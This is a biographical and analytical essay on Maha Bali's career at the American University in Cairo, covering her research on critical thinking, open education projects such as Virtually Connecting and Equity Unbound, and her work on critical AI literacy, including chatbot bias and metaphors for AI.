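# Maha Bali: career and path to writing about generative AI

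## Education and work at the American University in Cairo

Maha Bali is an Egyptian scholar of education and a faculty developer, which means she helps university teachers improve their courses and teaching. She works at the Center for Learning and Teaching of the American University in Cairo (AUC) as a professor of practice, a rank that recognises professional expertise, in her case in teaching and faculty development. She has written about critical thinking, open and online education, and intercultural learning. Since 2023 she has also written about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request.

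AUC is a private, non-profit university that teaches in English on the American liberal arts model, in which students of every major also take core courses in science, social science and the humanities. American Protestant missionaries founded it in 1919. According to Bali's doctoral thesis, *Critical Thinking in Context* (2013), Egyptians made up 81 per cent of the undergraduates in 2007. Most students came from the country's higher social classes, since no private university in Egypt cost more.

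### Degrees and posts

Bali graduated from AUC in 2001 with a BSc in computer science. She has worked in faculty development since 2003, according to *Maha Bali*, a profile on the site of AMICAL, a consortium of American-style universities. She earned an MEd in eLearning in January 2006 and a PhD in education in November 2013, both from the University of Sheffield in Britain. Her MEd thesis was on online discussions in courses that mix classroom and online teaching.

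From 2008 to 2014 she also taught part-time as an adjunct in AUC's Graduate School of Education, where her courses included educational technology for teachers. She became associate professor of practice in January 2014. Her January 2019 CV, the source for these dates, still lists that rank. By 2024 *Maha Bali*, a committee page of the open education organisation OEGlobal, listed her as professor of practice. AUC's own profile, also titled *Maha Bali*, gives this rank too, but not the date of her promotion.

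British universities often call a faculty developer an academic developer. At AUC, faculty developers run workshops, advise instructors one to one, help them design courses (especially online and blended ones) and assess how well the teaching works. Instructors also invite Bali to observe their classes or survey their students. One technique she recommends is the "minute paper", in which students take a minute or so to write answers to two questions. The teacher uses the answers to adjust the teaching rather than to grade students. Bali's article on the technique appears on *Maha Bali*, a page in the University of Central Florida's collection of teaching practices.

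### The doctoral thesis

AUC's slogan was "Better thinkers, better futures", and Bali began her research suspecting that the slogan was overrated. As a teaching assistant, she had noticed that students differed widely in how critically they thought. She therefore set out to learn which experiences inside and outside the university help or hinder the critical thinking of Egyptian undergraduates at AUC, and how those experiences affect students of different backgrounds. Earlier researchers had mostly correlated standardised test scores with factors such as participation in student clubs. Bali thought teachers could learn little from such correlations about how a particular activity changed a particular student, so she chose interviews instead.

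She drew her sample from Scientific Thinking, a required course where she had been the assistant. She and the instructor had already sorted students' online postings using a scale developed by the American psychologist William Perry. At the lowest levels, students believe that authorities hold the right answers. In the middle, they see any opinion as being as good as another, and higher up they judge claims by evidence and context. Bali picked a group of the stronger thinkers who varied in major, schooling, gender and religion. She contacted nineteen and interviewed thirteen, by internet call because she was then living in the United States. Each student estimated how well they could question authority, weigh sources, notice their own biases and so on, both before AUC and at the time of the interview, and explained what had made the difference. Bali then interviewed eight instructors and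 six administrators about the courses and activities the students had mentioned.

Bali came up with the list of abilities herself. She had considered working out a shared definition with AUC's instructors, but decided against it because of her experience as a faculty developer. In workshops on critical thinking, some instructors had seemed to produce impressive definitions rather than describe what they taught.

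Four parts of an AUC education stood out in the interviews:

- the liberal arts courses, for their variety and their style of teaching
- the courses in rhetoric and composition, which teach research and argument through writing
- learning in real or realistic settings, such as internships, community projects and Model United Nations, a simulation of UN diplomacy
- contact with people from other cultures

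Students did not have equal access to these opportunities. Those from international schools arrived with practice in debate and research essays, while those who had followed the Egyptian national curriculum, which emphasised memorisation, had little practice in either. Bali's account of two computer science students shows that access also depended on confidence. Kenzy (all the names are pseudonyms) avoided extracurricular activities for fear of running out of time, and did not apply for internships through the careers office because she felt she could not handle an interview. AUC ran workshops on both time management and interviewing. She took a place at a company belonging to a friend's father, and had nothing to say about its effect on her thinking. Kamal, from the provincial city of Tanta, kept applying after rejections, and extracurricular activities became the greatest influence on his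 thinking. Bali concluded that a university cannot offer opportunities and leave students to find them, and she suggested individual mentoring throughout their studies.

The pair's backgrounds also complicate the account of schooling. Kamal had studied only the Egyptian curriculum, while Kenzy had taken British A-levels at an Egyptian school. Kamal credited his parents with encouraging his questions.

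Bali's other main criticism was that much of the thinking AUC fostered was what she called instrumental. Students learned to solve problems and find faults in arguments, but nobody asked them to question the frameworks they were working within.

The thirteen students interviewed were all already good critical thinkers, so the interviews can trace how they developed that ability but cannot show how many AUC students do so or how much the university contributes. Bali said she was not checking the accuracy of the growth that students reported. Only three of the thirteen had come through the Egyptian national curriculum, which is weak support for a claim about unequal preparation, and she acknowledged that more such students would have enriched the data. She named other limits. Selecting students by online postings could favour good writers, and the most eloquent interviewees take up the most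 space. She dropped a plan to observe classes for the study, so her account of teaching relies largely on what people said about it, and the instructors who knew her were the quickest to agree to an interview. She was also studying her own employer. The research dates from 2007 to 2010, before the January 2011 uprising that removed President Hosni Mubarak.

### Critical thinking and context

When Bali wrote her doctoral proposal, she believed she had found the authoritative definition of critical thinking. It came from the 1990 Delphi report, in which Peter Facione set down the consensus of more than forty experts, most of them North American. They described critical thinking as purposeful, self-regulating judgement and broke it into skills such as analysis, evaluation and inference, and dispositions such as open-mindedness. American universities, including AUC, mostly follow this view.

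Bali lost her confidence as she read further. Stephen Brookfield, a scholar of adult education, takes critical thinking to mean questioning the assumptions behind one's habits and being ready to act differently. Ronald Barnett, a British theorist of higher education, extended it to three domains: knowledge, the self and the world. Critical pedagogy, an approach to teaching associated with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, differs even more from the list of skills. Its followers ask whom education serves and how it can reduce injustice, and they combine reflection with collective action. They object that the usual training prepares citizens to choose among existing options, such as two parties on a ballot, but not to create new ones. Bali reports critics' reply that critical pedagogy can itself become indoctrination. She still drew on the approach when she asked whose knowledge AUC's curriculum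 favours and which students have access to it.

She found the point about options decisive for Egypt. After 2011, Egyptians had to build political alternatives almost from nothing, so learning to choose well among the available ones would not be enough. Questioning was also riskier in Egypt, where a political blogger could be arrested for the kind that an American teacher rewards.

In 1997 the linguist Dwight Atkinson argued that critical thinking may be less a teachable skill than a social practice that people absorb from their culture, and that teaching it to non-native speakers may therefore cause cultural problems. Bali agreed that students who grow up where people argue in class and in the media are familiar with critical thinking in a way others are not, and that a teacher of a mixed class needs to know this. But she rejected the idea that critical thinking is foreign to Egypt. Islamic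 scholarship has *ijtihad*, the reasoning by which jurists apply religious law to new situations, and Egyptians debate politics in the street. When foreign students struggle, the cause may be language or teaching methods.

The case of Noha, one of the thirteen students, is a useful check on the claim that context matters. Her Egyptian school had taught her that the teacher is always right, and she said this had limited her confidence in her own intelligence, which was recovering only slowly. A comparative religion course, a political science professor and an internship in the United States changed her thinking most. Even before then, she could probably question some sources, if she resembled the students in *Critical Citizenship for Critical Times*, an article for the higher education outlet Al-Fanar. Bali (2013) reported in it that students whose schooling made it hard to question professors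 were more willing to question local and foreign media.

So the same people doubt in one setting and defer in another. This fits Bali's view, but it also fits the rival view that students have a general skill and hold it back where using it has drawbacks or is unfamiliar. The Delphi experts had separated skills from the disposition to use them. The pattern is good evidence that context determines when people think critically, but not that the ability changes from place to place.

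Robert Ennis and Richard Paul, two leading figures of the American critical thinking movement, defended the rival view that critical thinking consists of general skills which a person can learn once and apply anywhere. Ennis pointed out that many everyday problems belong to no academic subject, so a student who learned to think only within subjects would be unprepared for them. If he was right, universities can teach critical thinking in a separate course and measure it with a standard test. Their chief opponent, John McPeck, replied that each discipline has its own standards for what counts as a good reason. In his view, evaluating a claim differs between history and physics, and students learn to do it by immersion in a field.

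Bali thought both sides had merit, but distrusted the evidence for general skills. She argued that students who have taken a critical thinking course do better on critical thinking tests partly because the course has trained them for similar situations. She also tested the question on herself by taking a graduate course on women and the Quran, having never studied gender or Islam academically. Her social science training and her knowledge of the text as a Muslim reader helped her start thinking critically, but the traditions of the discipline took time to learn. This was partial transfer, in one highly educated person. The interviews provide firmer evidence, because political science students applied what they had learned in rhetoric courses to their majors, while students of science, engineering and business did not. Even this difference has a simpler explanation, since students in the applied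 majors also reported that their majors gave them less practice in research and writing.

Bali eventually answered that citizens do need a general critical ability, but a different one from the rules of informal logic. She meant the questioning that adults bring to the media, politics, work and personal relationships. An engineer's problem-solving may carry over to many tasks without leading to questions about social injustice, so teachers have to cultivate that questioning deliberately. She accepts Ennis's point about everyday problems but shifts the argument from what critical thinking is to what it is for. This does not resolve the question of transfer. She noted that her own interview definition assumed a general skill.

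By the end of the thesis she had added a social dimension to Barnett's three domains, arguing that a critic should first understand another worldview with empathy. She had concluded from the events of 2011 to 2013 that Egyptians had a "criticality that can destroy but not construct", since they could bring down a regime but not agree on what should follow.

Bali returned to the cultural side of critical thinking in 2015. Her chapter "Critical thinking through a multicultural lens", in *The Palgrave Handbook of Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, which Barnett co-edited, discusses the cultural challenges of teaching it. The handbook has a separate section on culture, but Cross (2015) wrote in *Book Review* that the opening chapters, on what critical thinking is, could ideally have included the concerns of non-Western perspectives. By Bali's argument, those concerns belong in the opening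 chapters because a definition of critical thinking that leaves out culture is not neutral.

### Undergraduate courses

Bali's undergraduate courses belong to AUC's core curriculum, which students of every major take. From 2014 she prepared and taught a module on educational game design within a course called Creative Thinking and Creative Problem-Solving. She also prepared and co-taught Creative Cairo, a special section in which students worked on the city's problems. In her thesis, Bali had called an AUC project to bring Cairo into its courses one of the "glimmers of hope" for a curriculum closer to students' lives. In spring 2015 she and her colleague Hoda Mostafa won an internal grant from a scheme of that kind for work on human-centred design, which starts from users' needs.

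In 2016 Bali published an article urging teachers to distinguish digital skills from digital literacies and to teach both. The next year she began teaching a course she had designed, Digital Literacies within an Intercultural Context. Equity Unbound, an open curriculum for intercultural learning, started alongside the course in September 2018. Bali kept revising the course, and in 2021 she and four co-authors published a chapter on several versions of it and on how to give students more say in their own learning. She has since added AI to the subjects she teaches, which include digital literacy and game design, according to *Maha Bali*, a recent biography in Electronic Book Review.

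## The blog, Virtually Connecting and Equity Unbound

### Reflecting Allowed and Hybrid Pedagogy

Bali publishes much of her thinking outside academic journals, on social media and on her blog, Reflecting Allowed. In her January 2019 CV, she referred readers to the blog for the full list of her publications. She also posts slides and recordings of her talks on her website, including "Hiding in the Open", her April 2017 keynote at a London conference on open educational resources. She now also writes about AI on the blog.

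Educators call this way of working open educational practices. The term covers teaching and scholarship done in public, or with freely shared materials, so that people outside the institution can take part.

*The Equity-Care Matrix* (Bali and Zamora, 2022) began as a question on Twitter. In 2020, Bali was preparing a joint keynote for OpenEd20, an open education conference, with Mia Zamora, who teaches English at Kean University in New Jersey. Bali asked her followers what care is without equity, and what equity is without care. She and Zamora recount that they had planned only to put a few of the answers on slides, but they noticed patterns and sorted the answers into a grid, which they presented in the keynote. They later turned it into an article for the Italian Journal of Educational Technology, adding research on care and justice. Each square of the grid still had several possible labels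 until the journal's reviewers and editors asked for one per square.

Bali and Zamora argued that tweets by thoughtful scholars deserve weight even without peer review, because the writers draw on their reading and experience. That is reasonable for collecting ideas, but the answers came only from people who happened to see Bali's question and chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of how common each situation is.

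Bali also became an editor of Hybrid Pedagogy, an online journal about teaching and digital technology, in May 2015, and a later University of Edinburgh biography still lists her as one. She had written for the journal since April 2014, when she and Shyam Sharma published a two-part article on inclusion in online education. In June 2015 the journal published a piece by Bali and seven co-authors about #rhizo14, an open online course. They wrote it as a collaborative autoethnography, research in which several authors analyse their own experiences together as evidence about a wider culture.

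Between 2014 and 2017, Bali helped run four connectivist MOOCs, open online courses in which participants learn largely by connecting with one another through blogs and social media. She and Zamora met through Twitter and courses like these.

### Virtually Connecting

People who watch an academic conference by livestream miss the conversations between sessions, which account for much of its value. In 2015 Bali and Rebecca Hogue, of the University of Ottawa and the University of Massachusetts Boston, piloted a remedy called #et4buddy at et4online, a conference on online learning. They described the pilot in Hybrid Pedagogy on 8 May. According to Bali's CV, Virtually Connecting, the volunteer group that grew out of the pilot, dates from the same month. That November the Connected Learning Alliance (2015) credited Bali and Hogue with leading the colleagues who built it.

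The group was meant for people who could not travel because of money, health, family or distance. Its members mentioned graduate students, adjuncts, scholars without a university post, mothers of young children and people in developing countries. By early 2016 it had more than 50 facilitators and over 200 active participants, according to *Ethos and Practice of a Connected Learning Movement* (2016), which Bali wrote with Autumm Caines, Hogue and Helen DeWaard.

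A Virtually Connecting session is a small video conversation between people at a conference and people elsewhere. Volunteers host it, with an "onsite buddy" at the venue and a "virtual buddy" online. Preparation can start weeks ahead, when volunteers invite speakers and other attendees. They may choose someone they want to meet, ask the organisers for suggestions, or search the programme for people who have never taken part. They then publish a schedule, and people who want to join remotely leave a comment or send a tweet. In 2016 the group used Google Hangouts on Air, which allowed ten devices in a call. When more people applied, the volunteers kept a waiting list, and team members usually gave up their own places to newcomers.

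On the day, the onsite buddy gathers the guests, usually for part of a coffee or lunch break. Virtual buddies run the call and handle email and social media. The guests talk informally instead of giving presentations. Where possible, the hosts livestream and record the conversation, and viewers outside the call can send questions through Twitter. To protect privacy at a patients' conference in Britain, the hosts recorded without a public stream and released the recording only after the participants agreed.

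Even the choice of room affects who takes part. Passers-by don't drop in on a closed room. In a corridor they can watch and ask to join, but they may also walk into the picture by accident, so the hosts try to seat the guests with a wall behind them.

Suzan Koseoglu, then a PhD student, described how a session helped her as a newcomer. She wanted to question Gardner Campbell, an influential figure in her field, about the plenary talk he had just given at et4online, but she felt shy about appearing in public. Turkish schools had taught her to respect hierarchy. In the session she asked him what she called basic questions, and he answered them.

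### The 2016 survey

Some critics soon felt that Virtually Connecting was an exclusive club, and others that it disrupted the conferences where it met. A few core members responded by presenting a manifesto at a conference in October 2015. They promised to try out suggestions for including more people, to take only a few minutes of attendees' informal time and never to put anyone on camera without consent. They called themselves "guerilla connectors" and did not promise to ask conference organisers for permission, since colleagues need nobody's approval to talk in a hallway.

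Bali and her co-authors ran a survey in February and March 2016 to find out whether participants thought the practice matched the manifesto. They emailed 230 people who had taken part as guests, volunteers or conference organisers, and 56 (24 per cent) replied.

Of the 56, 47 described their experience as mostly positive, six as mixed and three as lukewarm. Fifty-one said the sessions had helped them expand their personal learning network, the people they learn from online. Thirty-nine disagreed that the group felt like an exclusive club, 11 were unsure and four agreed. Forty-three disagreed that it disrupted face-to-face interaction, and four agreed.

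These figures are weak evidence against the critics. People who had stayed away because the group looked like a clique, or who resented the cameras in the corridor, did not receive the survey. Many respondents had hosted sessions, 17 as virtual buddies and 14 as onsite buddies, with some possibly counted in both groups. Bali and colleagues acknowledged that people with bad experiences were less likely to answer, and that some non-participants might find the sessions disruptive. Given who answered, the 15 people who agreed with the "exclusive club" description or were unsure about it are more informative than the 39 who rejected it. Joe Murphy, who was unsure, called it a fairly inclusive club but said some people might be too shy to discover how friendly its members were.

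The respondents gave clearer advice on expansion, with 41 wanting sessions at conferences in more countries and 29 wanting them at conferences in more fields. By then the group had worked in seven countries, including Egypt, but the patients' conference was its only event outside educational technology. Respondents disagreed about how official the group should become. Jamison Miller wanted sessions to be a proper part of the conference programme, while Penny Bentley feared that the group would lose its grassroots character.

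Bali was still co-director in January 2019. More recent biographies list her only as co-founder, and it is unclear whether the volunteers still hold sessions.

### Intentionally equitable hospitality

The volunteers' experience of hosting led to the more general idea of intentionally equitable hospitality, which is that hosts of a learning space must actively make room for people who would otherwise miss out. In May 2019, Bali, Caines and colleagues described in *Intentionally Equitable Hospitality in Hybrid Video Dialogue* how onsite and virtual buddies can host a fair and welcoming conversation when some people share a room and others join remotely. NWP Radio (2020), a podcast for teachers of writing, credited the concept to Caines.

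Bali and colleagues wanted hosts to pursue equity by challenging the power structures that give some people better access than others, not just by treating everyone alike. In Bali and Zamora's later summary, hosts do this both when they design an event and when they facilitate it. They try to stop powerful participants from crowding out the rest, and they let people join on their own terms instead of assuming they know how each person wants to be seen and heard. Team members had practised the idea before it had a name, by giving up their places to newcomers. The work also continues after the event. *4 phases of Intentionally Equitable Hospitality*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, says that the last phase is sustaining the community and that it is hard to see how to do that after a one-off workshop.

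A free video call that anyone may join is a hard case for the idea. Suppose the call is in English and takes place during an afternoon coffee break in California, when it is the middle of the night in Cairo. One person who wants to attend has a poor connection, another reads English well but speaks it slowly, and a third is afraid of asking a foolish question in front of a famous professor.

Hosts can do most for the third person. They can send a personal invitation, keep the group small and decide not to record. They can help the slow speaker by managing turns and welcoming typed comments, although a fast conversation among fluent speakers will still be tiring to follow. They can offer the person in Cairo a recording, but the volunteers had said they cared more about conversation than content, and someone watching a recording cannot take part in the conversation. A different meeting time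 would help that person but might exclude people elsewhere. The poor connection is largely beyond the hosts' control.

Bali and her co-authors had conceded much of this in 2016, when they wrote that access to a session depended on good internet, technical skills, fluent English and a willingness to appear on a recorded livestream. In a 2020 essay on Zoom, Caines pointed out that the software also lets a host mute people or send them to separate rooms without asking, and that anyone who refuses to be recorded has to leave the meeting. A considerate host can avoid using some of these powers, but still has them. Hospitality therefore works best against barriers that arise within a conversation, while removing those that keep people from joining it requires money, infrastructure or political change.

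### Equity Unbound

Equity Unbound, the open curriculum that started alongside Bali's digital literacies course in September 2018, applied similar ideas to teaching. Bali created it with Zamora and Catherine Cronin, an open education scholar in Ireland. They first designed it so their students could work together across their courses, and they let educators and students elsewhere join. It focused on equity, intercultural learning and digital literacies.

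Biographies of Bali describe her as either a co-founder or a co-facilitator of Equity Unbound. In the earliest source, her CV of January 2019, she wrote that she "co-facilitated" it. She called herself "co-founder" of Virtually Connecting there, so she may have chosen the more modest word on purpose. Her profiles from the American University in Cairo and OEGlobal also use "co-facilitator". But by September 2020 NWP Radio was calling Bali, Cronin and Zamora the "educator-founders" of Equity Unbound, and Bali and Zamora wrote in 2022 that the three had co-founded it. Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, also lists her as co-founder. The two descriptions are compatible, since she helped to start the project and to run it.

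When the COVID-19 pandemic closed campuses in March 2020, Bali and Zamora began Continuity with Care, a branch of Equity Unbound meant to help teachers move online while looking after their students' wellbeing and their own. They collected resources in a shared online document and held video conversations for educators and students. After the first conversation, educators from several countries formed a private message group on Twitter that lasted more than a year. Its members met with loose agendas or none, kept their cameras on or off, typed if they preferred not to speak, and could withdraw for weeks without being criticized. Because they lived in many time zones, someone was usually available when another member needed support. Socially Just Academia also grew out of Equity Unbound.

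Bali, Zamora and Caines then assembled a collection of activities for building community in online classes, with support from OneHE, a professional development organisation for university teachers. The collection includes introductions, warm-ups and formats for later discussion. *Intentionally equitable hospitality*, a chapter on the project, reports that most contributions came from Egypt and the United States, and others from countries including Kenya, Lebanon, Iraq, Australia and Britain. Some activities draw on Theatre of the Oppressed, a Brazilian method that uses acting to examine injustice. Many of the others use Liberating Structures, a set of simple formats for involving everyone in a group discussion. Liberating Structures did not originate in the Global South, but educators from there contributed most of the collection's section on them.

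MYFest, the most recent branch, is a three-month professional learning programme. Its organisers wrote in Inside Higher Ed that, unlike a conference of two or three days, the programme gave people time to form relationships and reflect on what they had learned. They told participants not to worry about missing events. Equity Unbound hosted MYFest again from June to August 2025, according to the notes to a 2025 podcast episode on Audible. OEGlobal gave Bali its Educator Award in 2023.

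### Open practices and social justice

Bali's projects rested on the hope that openness would help people whom universities usually exclude. In 2020 she examined that hope with Cronin and Rajiv Jhangiani. Bali, Cronin and Jhangiani (2020), in *Framing Open Educational Practices from a Social Justice Perspective*, first classified open practices along three axes:

- from a focus on content, such as a free textbook, to a focus on process, such as a public discussion
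- from teacher-centred to learner-centred
- from mainly pedagogical aims to mainly social justice aims

They then asked whom each practice helps, and in which contexts. They adapted the framework from Hodgkinson-Williams and Trotter's *A Social Justice Framework for Understanding Open Educational Resources and Practices*. It draws on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who defines social justice as "parity of participation", meaning that people can take part in social life as equals. Injustice can be economic, when people lack resources; cultural, when others disregard their knowledge or identity; or political, when they have no say in decisions. An open practice may be transformative (changing the causes of an injustice), ameliorative (relieving only its effects), neutral or negative on each dimension.

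Bali and Zamora later gave an example of this difference. A university that pays for its students' mobile internet relieves a disadvantage. If it persuades the government to make learning platforms free to use on mobile networks, it changes the conditions that caused the disadvantage.

Bali and colleagues applied the framework to six practices: shared annotation of texts, Wikipedia editing, open networked courses, public scholarship, teaching materials made by students, and Virtually Connecting. Virtually Connecting has a mixed record under this framework. It spares remote participants the cost of travel, but leaves conferences as expensive as before. It also lets scholars from poorer countries question keynote speakers, provided they can do so in English. The framework is useful because it separates these effects, so readers can see where a practice succeeds and where it fails, but it does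 not determine how to weigh the effects when they conflict.

### The equity-care matrix

The matrix that grew out of Bali's question on Twitter deals with the related problem of institutions that may have fair rules or kind people but not both. Bali and Zamora combined the two qualities to get four categories.

| | Without equity | With equity |
|---|---|---|
| **Without care** | Systemic injustice | Contractual equity |
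| **With care** | Partial care | Socially just care |

Contractual equity exists on paper. A university may have a policy for disabled students, for example, but notify their professors too late to adapt the course. One person who answered Bali's question described a programme that changed its admission criteria to help disadvantaged applicants, then gave them no extra support after they enrolled.

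Care is "partial" both because only some people provide it and because they tend to favour those they notice or identify with. Bali used her own work in spring 2020 as an example. Just before AUC closed its campus, she and her manager worked from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. planning the move online, while anxious instructors phoned and texted her for help. Even after the centre had set up regular Zoom sessions and workshops, calls started at 7 a.m. A few people were providing the support that the whole university needed. Bali and Zamora similarly criticised universities that offered staff wellbeing workshops while giving them larger classes and extra courses.

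Socially just care combines fair structures with personal attention. Everyone shares responsibility for it, and those who receive it help decide what form it takes.

The anthropologist Donna Lanclos, who answered Bali, did not accept that equity needs care. She wrote: "I don't need my institution to care for me. I need equity." On this view, good rules protect people because they work even when nobody feels kindly towards those people. Bali and Zamora replied that rules fail when the people who apply them do not share the values behind them. The late notice to professors fits their argument, but too few staff or weak enforcement could cause the same delay. The dispute is partly about what "equity" means. Lanclos meant structures that actually secure fair treatment, whereas Bali and Zamora describe contractual equity as a promise that an institution does not keep.

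Another respondent, Bowles, objected that care and equity are both choices made by people with the power to decide how others are treated. Because of this objection, Bali and Zamora want recipients to take part in the design. But they saw that people who have never had much choice may choose within the limits they already know. Students of colour who have read only white male authors may pick more books by white men when a teacher invites them to choose the reading, and students short of money may pick whatever is cheapest.

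## From criticism of educational technology to critical AI literacy

### Objections before ChatGPT

Bali had criticised AI in education before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a column probably from 2017, she worried about bias in AI systems and about automated decisions replacing human ones. She also thought people had too narrow an idea of what teachers do. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quoted her asking what value a machine's feedback has for students when the purpose of teaching is to help them express themselves to other people. She feared that computer scientists were pressing ahead and ignoring the ethical debate about their work.

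Bali had built a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, for her undergraduate project in computer science. Her digital literacies course had also covered bias in AI long before ChatGPT was released.

She still objects to automated feedback. In November 2024, she told the podcast host Bonni Stachowiak (2024), in *Cultivating critical AI literacies with Maha Bali*, that if a student writes an essay with AI, and the teacher runs it through an AI detector and has AI comment on it, nobody has written or read anything. She said that perhaps the essay was unnecessary in the first place. She would let students ask AI for comments on their own, but thinks teachers should still give human feedback, with smaller classes or more assistants if they lack the time.

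### The 2023 definition

As a faculty developer, Bali had to help AUC's instructors respond to ChatGPT. She began testing it in January 2023, between semesters, and her department then ran workshops, panels and open conversations. The department first advised instructors to give their assignments to ChatGPT, with a little prompting, and see whether it could do them. If it could, the department said, they should probably change the assignment, or have students do it orally or on paper in class.

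On 1 April 2023 Bali published a blog post titled "What I mean when I say critical AI literacy". *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef et al., 2024) quotes her definition, which gives "critical" three senses. The first is critical thinking, meaning scepticism and questioning. The second comes from critical pedagogy and concerns social justice, including inequalities that AI may worsen, reproduce or create. The third is critique of AI's potential harms and of the accuracy of its output. Bali remarked that the third could also come from combining the first two.

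The senses overlap, but they lead to different questions. When a chatbot summarises a reading, a sceptical student checks the summary against the original. A student trained in critical pedagogy also asks, even when the summary is accurate, whose writing the company used to build the chatbot and which classmates can afford the better version.

Race and colonialism were part of Bali's work on AI from early on. In *Reflecting on Race and AI*, her slides for a Warwick panel on 1 June 2023, Bali (2023) quoted the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres on how colonial ways of thinking outlast colonial rule. In 2024, as a fellow at the London School of Economics' higher education blog, she wrote there that being critical includes cultivating learners' disposition to redress injustice.

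### More than prompting

By March 2024 Bali had expanded the definition into a model for teaching. She presented it in a keynote at LILAC, an information literacy conference, which McKinney (2024), in *#LILAC24 Keynote 2*, reported live. Her later slides list five parts:

- understanding how generative AI works
- recognising inequalities and biases
- examining ethical issues, such as companies' use of people's work without consent
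- writing effective prompts
- judging when it is appropriate to use AI

Many short courses on AI teach mainly the fourth skill, prompting. In her slides for a webinar, *Approaching Critical AI Literacy for Students and Faculty with Compassion*, Bali (2025) covered it in two lines, recommending demonstration and trial and error and noting that many free courses exist. She gave far more space to bias. Someone who is good at prompting can get a better answer from a chatbot but may not know whether to trust it, or whether they should have used a chatbot at all.

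Bali nevertheless wants students and teachers to use the tools. She told Stachowiak that this part of her model comes from *A Pedagogy for Liberation*, a book of dialogues between Paulo Freire and the American educator Ira Shor. They argue that oppressed people must learn the dominant culture to survive economically, and must also learn to criticise it. Bali applies this to AI, arguing that people who have never tried it cannot judge the claim that it will transform education, and that teachers who avoid it do not know what their students have access to. She said that the climate impact and the exploitation of workers would normally make her refuse a product, but she thinks faculty developers cannot refuse this one because a whole institution needs their help with it.

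The analogy with Freire and Shor assumes that students will need AI to earn a living, which someone who rejects the technology may dispute. Atef and Bali (2025), in *Whose metaphor is it anyway?*, say that people should question AI's biases and ethics before considering whether it has appropriate uses. This is in some tension with Bali's teaching, since many of her lessons on bias require students to use AI. Her position is consistent if trying a tool to examine it differs from relying on it for one's work, though a student can easily go from trying it to relying on it.

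### Teaching about bias

Bali's first activity with students is usually Quick, Draw!, a free Google game in which an AI system guesses what a player is doodling. It often guesses before the player finishes, because most people begin a drawing the same way. Bali then asks who had to draw a hospital. The game recognises a building with a cross or an H, but not one with a crescent, the usual symbol in the Islamic world, even when people play in Arabic. Students can see from this how a system that learns from the majority of its users fails the rest.

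She attributes such failures to the training data. A chatbot makes more factual errors about a culture that is poorly represented in the data, and what data there is may come from outsiders, whose prejudices the chatbot repeats. AUC instructors who taught Arab and Islamic history found factual errors, including buildings attributed to people from a different period. When asked for a table of modern Egyptian leaders with photographs, Google's Gemini used a picture of the boxer Muhammad Ali for Muhammad Ali Pasha, a nineteenth-century ruler.

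For the second kind, Bali tested five chatbots. She told Stachowiak that ChatGPT doesn't give a stereotyped answer when asked outright whether people of one nationality are more likely to be terrorists, so she instead asked each system to define terrorism and give five examples. Most of the examples involved Islamists: three of the five in one system, four in another and, she thought, all five in a third.

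The test shows that a chatbot's refusal of a crude question reveals little about its other answers. It is less useful as a measure of bias, because chatbots vary their answers. Measuring bias would require many repetitions and a standard for what a fair list of examples would contain. Bali's slides cite research by Bai and colleagues, who likewise found that language models can pass tests of explicit bias and still have implicit biases.

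Bali quotes Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, who argues that statistical systems would decide against people who differ from the majority even if the data represented everyone in proportion. This argument applies most directly when institutions use AI to select people, and Bali opposes its use in university admissions. She says that an AI system, unlike an official, cannot be held to account for discrimination.

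### Metaphors for AI

In May 2023 a teacher at Texas A&M University failed several students after pasting their work into ChatGPT and asking whether the chatbot had written it. ChatGPT wrongly answered yes. It has no record of its past output, but the teacher had imagined it as something like a person who remembers. Gupta and colleagues open with this case to show that the way people picture AI affects how they use it.

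The four authors were Anuj Gupta, a doctoral candidate in rhetoric at the University of Arizona; Yasser Atef, an undergraduate at AUC; Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a Californian community college; and Bali. They collected metaphors for AI from research, blogs, Twitter and workshops, and made up some of their own. Their method was collaborative autoethnography, which Bali had used in 2015 to write about an online course. Each of them answered seven questions about every metaphor on a separate spreadsheet:

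1. What feelings does it evoke?
2. Where does it help us understand AI?
3. What perspective on AI does it encourage?
4. Where is it helpful, and where harmful?
5. Is its view of AI generally positive or negative?
6. What issues of accessibility or equity does it bring out?
7. How does it portray the relationship between humans and AI?

They then compared answers over Zoom and in shared documents, and sorted the metaphors by how human each makes AI seem and by three types of literacy described by Stuart Selber, a scholar of writing and technology. In functional literacy, a technology is a tool to use well. In critical literacy, it is something to question, and rhetorical literacy combines the two. The table gives some of their examples.

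| | Human | Animal, plant or humanlike | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | assistant, tutor | | calculator for words |
| **Critical** | mansplainer, *fahlawi* | stochastic parrot, wolf in sheep's clothing | fast food, colonizing loudspeaker |
| **Rhetorical** | clueless intern | cute, hapless robot | atlas, levelling the playing field |

A *fahlawi*, in colloquial Egyptian Arabic, is someone who pretends to know more than he does, like a passer-by who gives confident but wrong directions. "Stochastic parrot" is a phrase by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The "colonizing loudspeaker" is a metaphor for how AI amplifies colonial viewpoints and makes them seem neutral because they come from a machine. It arose from workshops Bali ran and from the authors' own conversations, and is a response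 to the claim that AI is no more biased than the internet.

Gupta and colleagues found that friendly human metaphors, such as "assistant", make chatbots easy to use but hide how they work and the harm they may do. Google, for instance, had its chatbot Bard introduce itself as a "creative and helpful collaborator". Purely critical metaphors, such as "colonizing loudspeaker", hide the benefits. A multilingual student of Gupta's said ChatGPT made him feel equal to his native English-speaking classmates. The group disagreed about whether AI might be sentient. Some thought its statistical workings ruled this out. Others replied that nobody can fully specify what produces human thought either, so it is too soon to settle the question with a metaphor like "calculator".

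They also reported that most of the metaphors made AI human or humanlike. Their grid is less clear, since it has more entries for inanimate things than for humans. The count also depends on which metaphors four people happened to collect, and they did not claim that their findings generalise.

By studying themselves, they could record why the same phrase struck a blind student in Cairo and a writing teacher in California differently. But they did not test the activity on a class and measure the results, so they could not show that discussing metaphors improves anyone's AI literacy. The best evidence they cite that metaphors affect behaviour is an experiment by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020), who described a conversational agent to users through different metaphors. People were less willing to adopt the agent when the metaphor suggested high competence.

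### "AI is stupid" and "AI as cane"

Atef and Bali continued the work as a pair. They exchanged WhatsApp messages and voice notes about metaphors they had heard, asked each other questions, and wrote up the results. This time they looked at who was speaking and who was listening.

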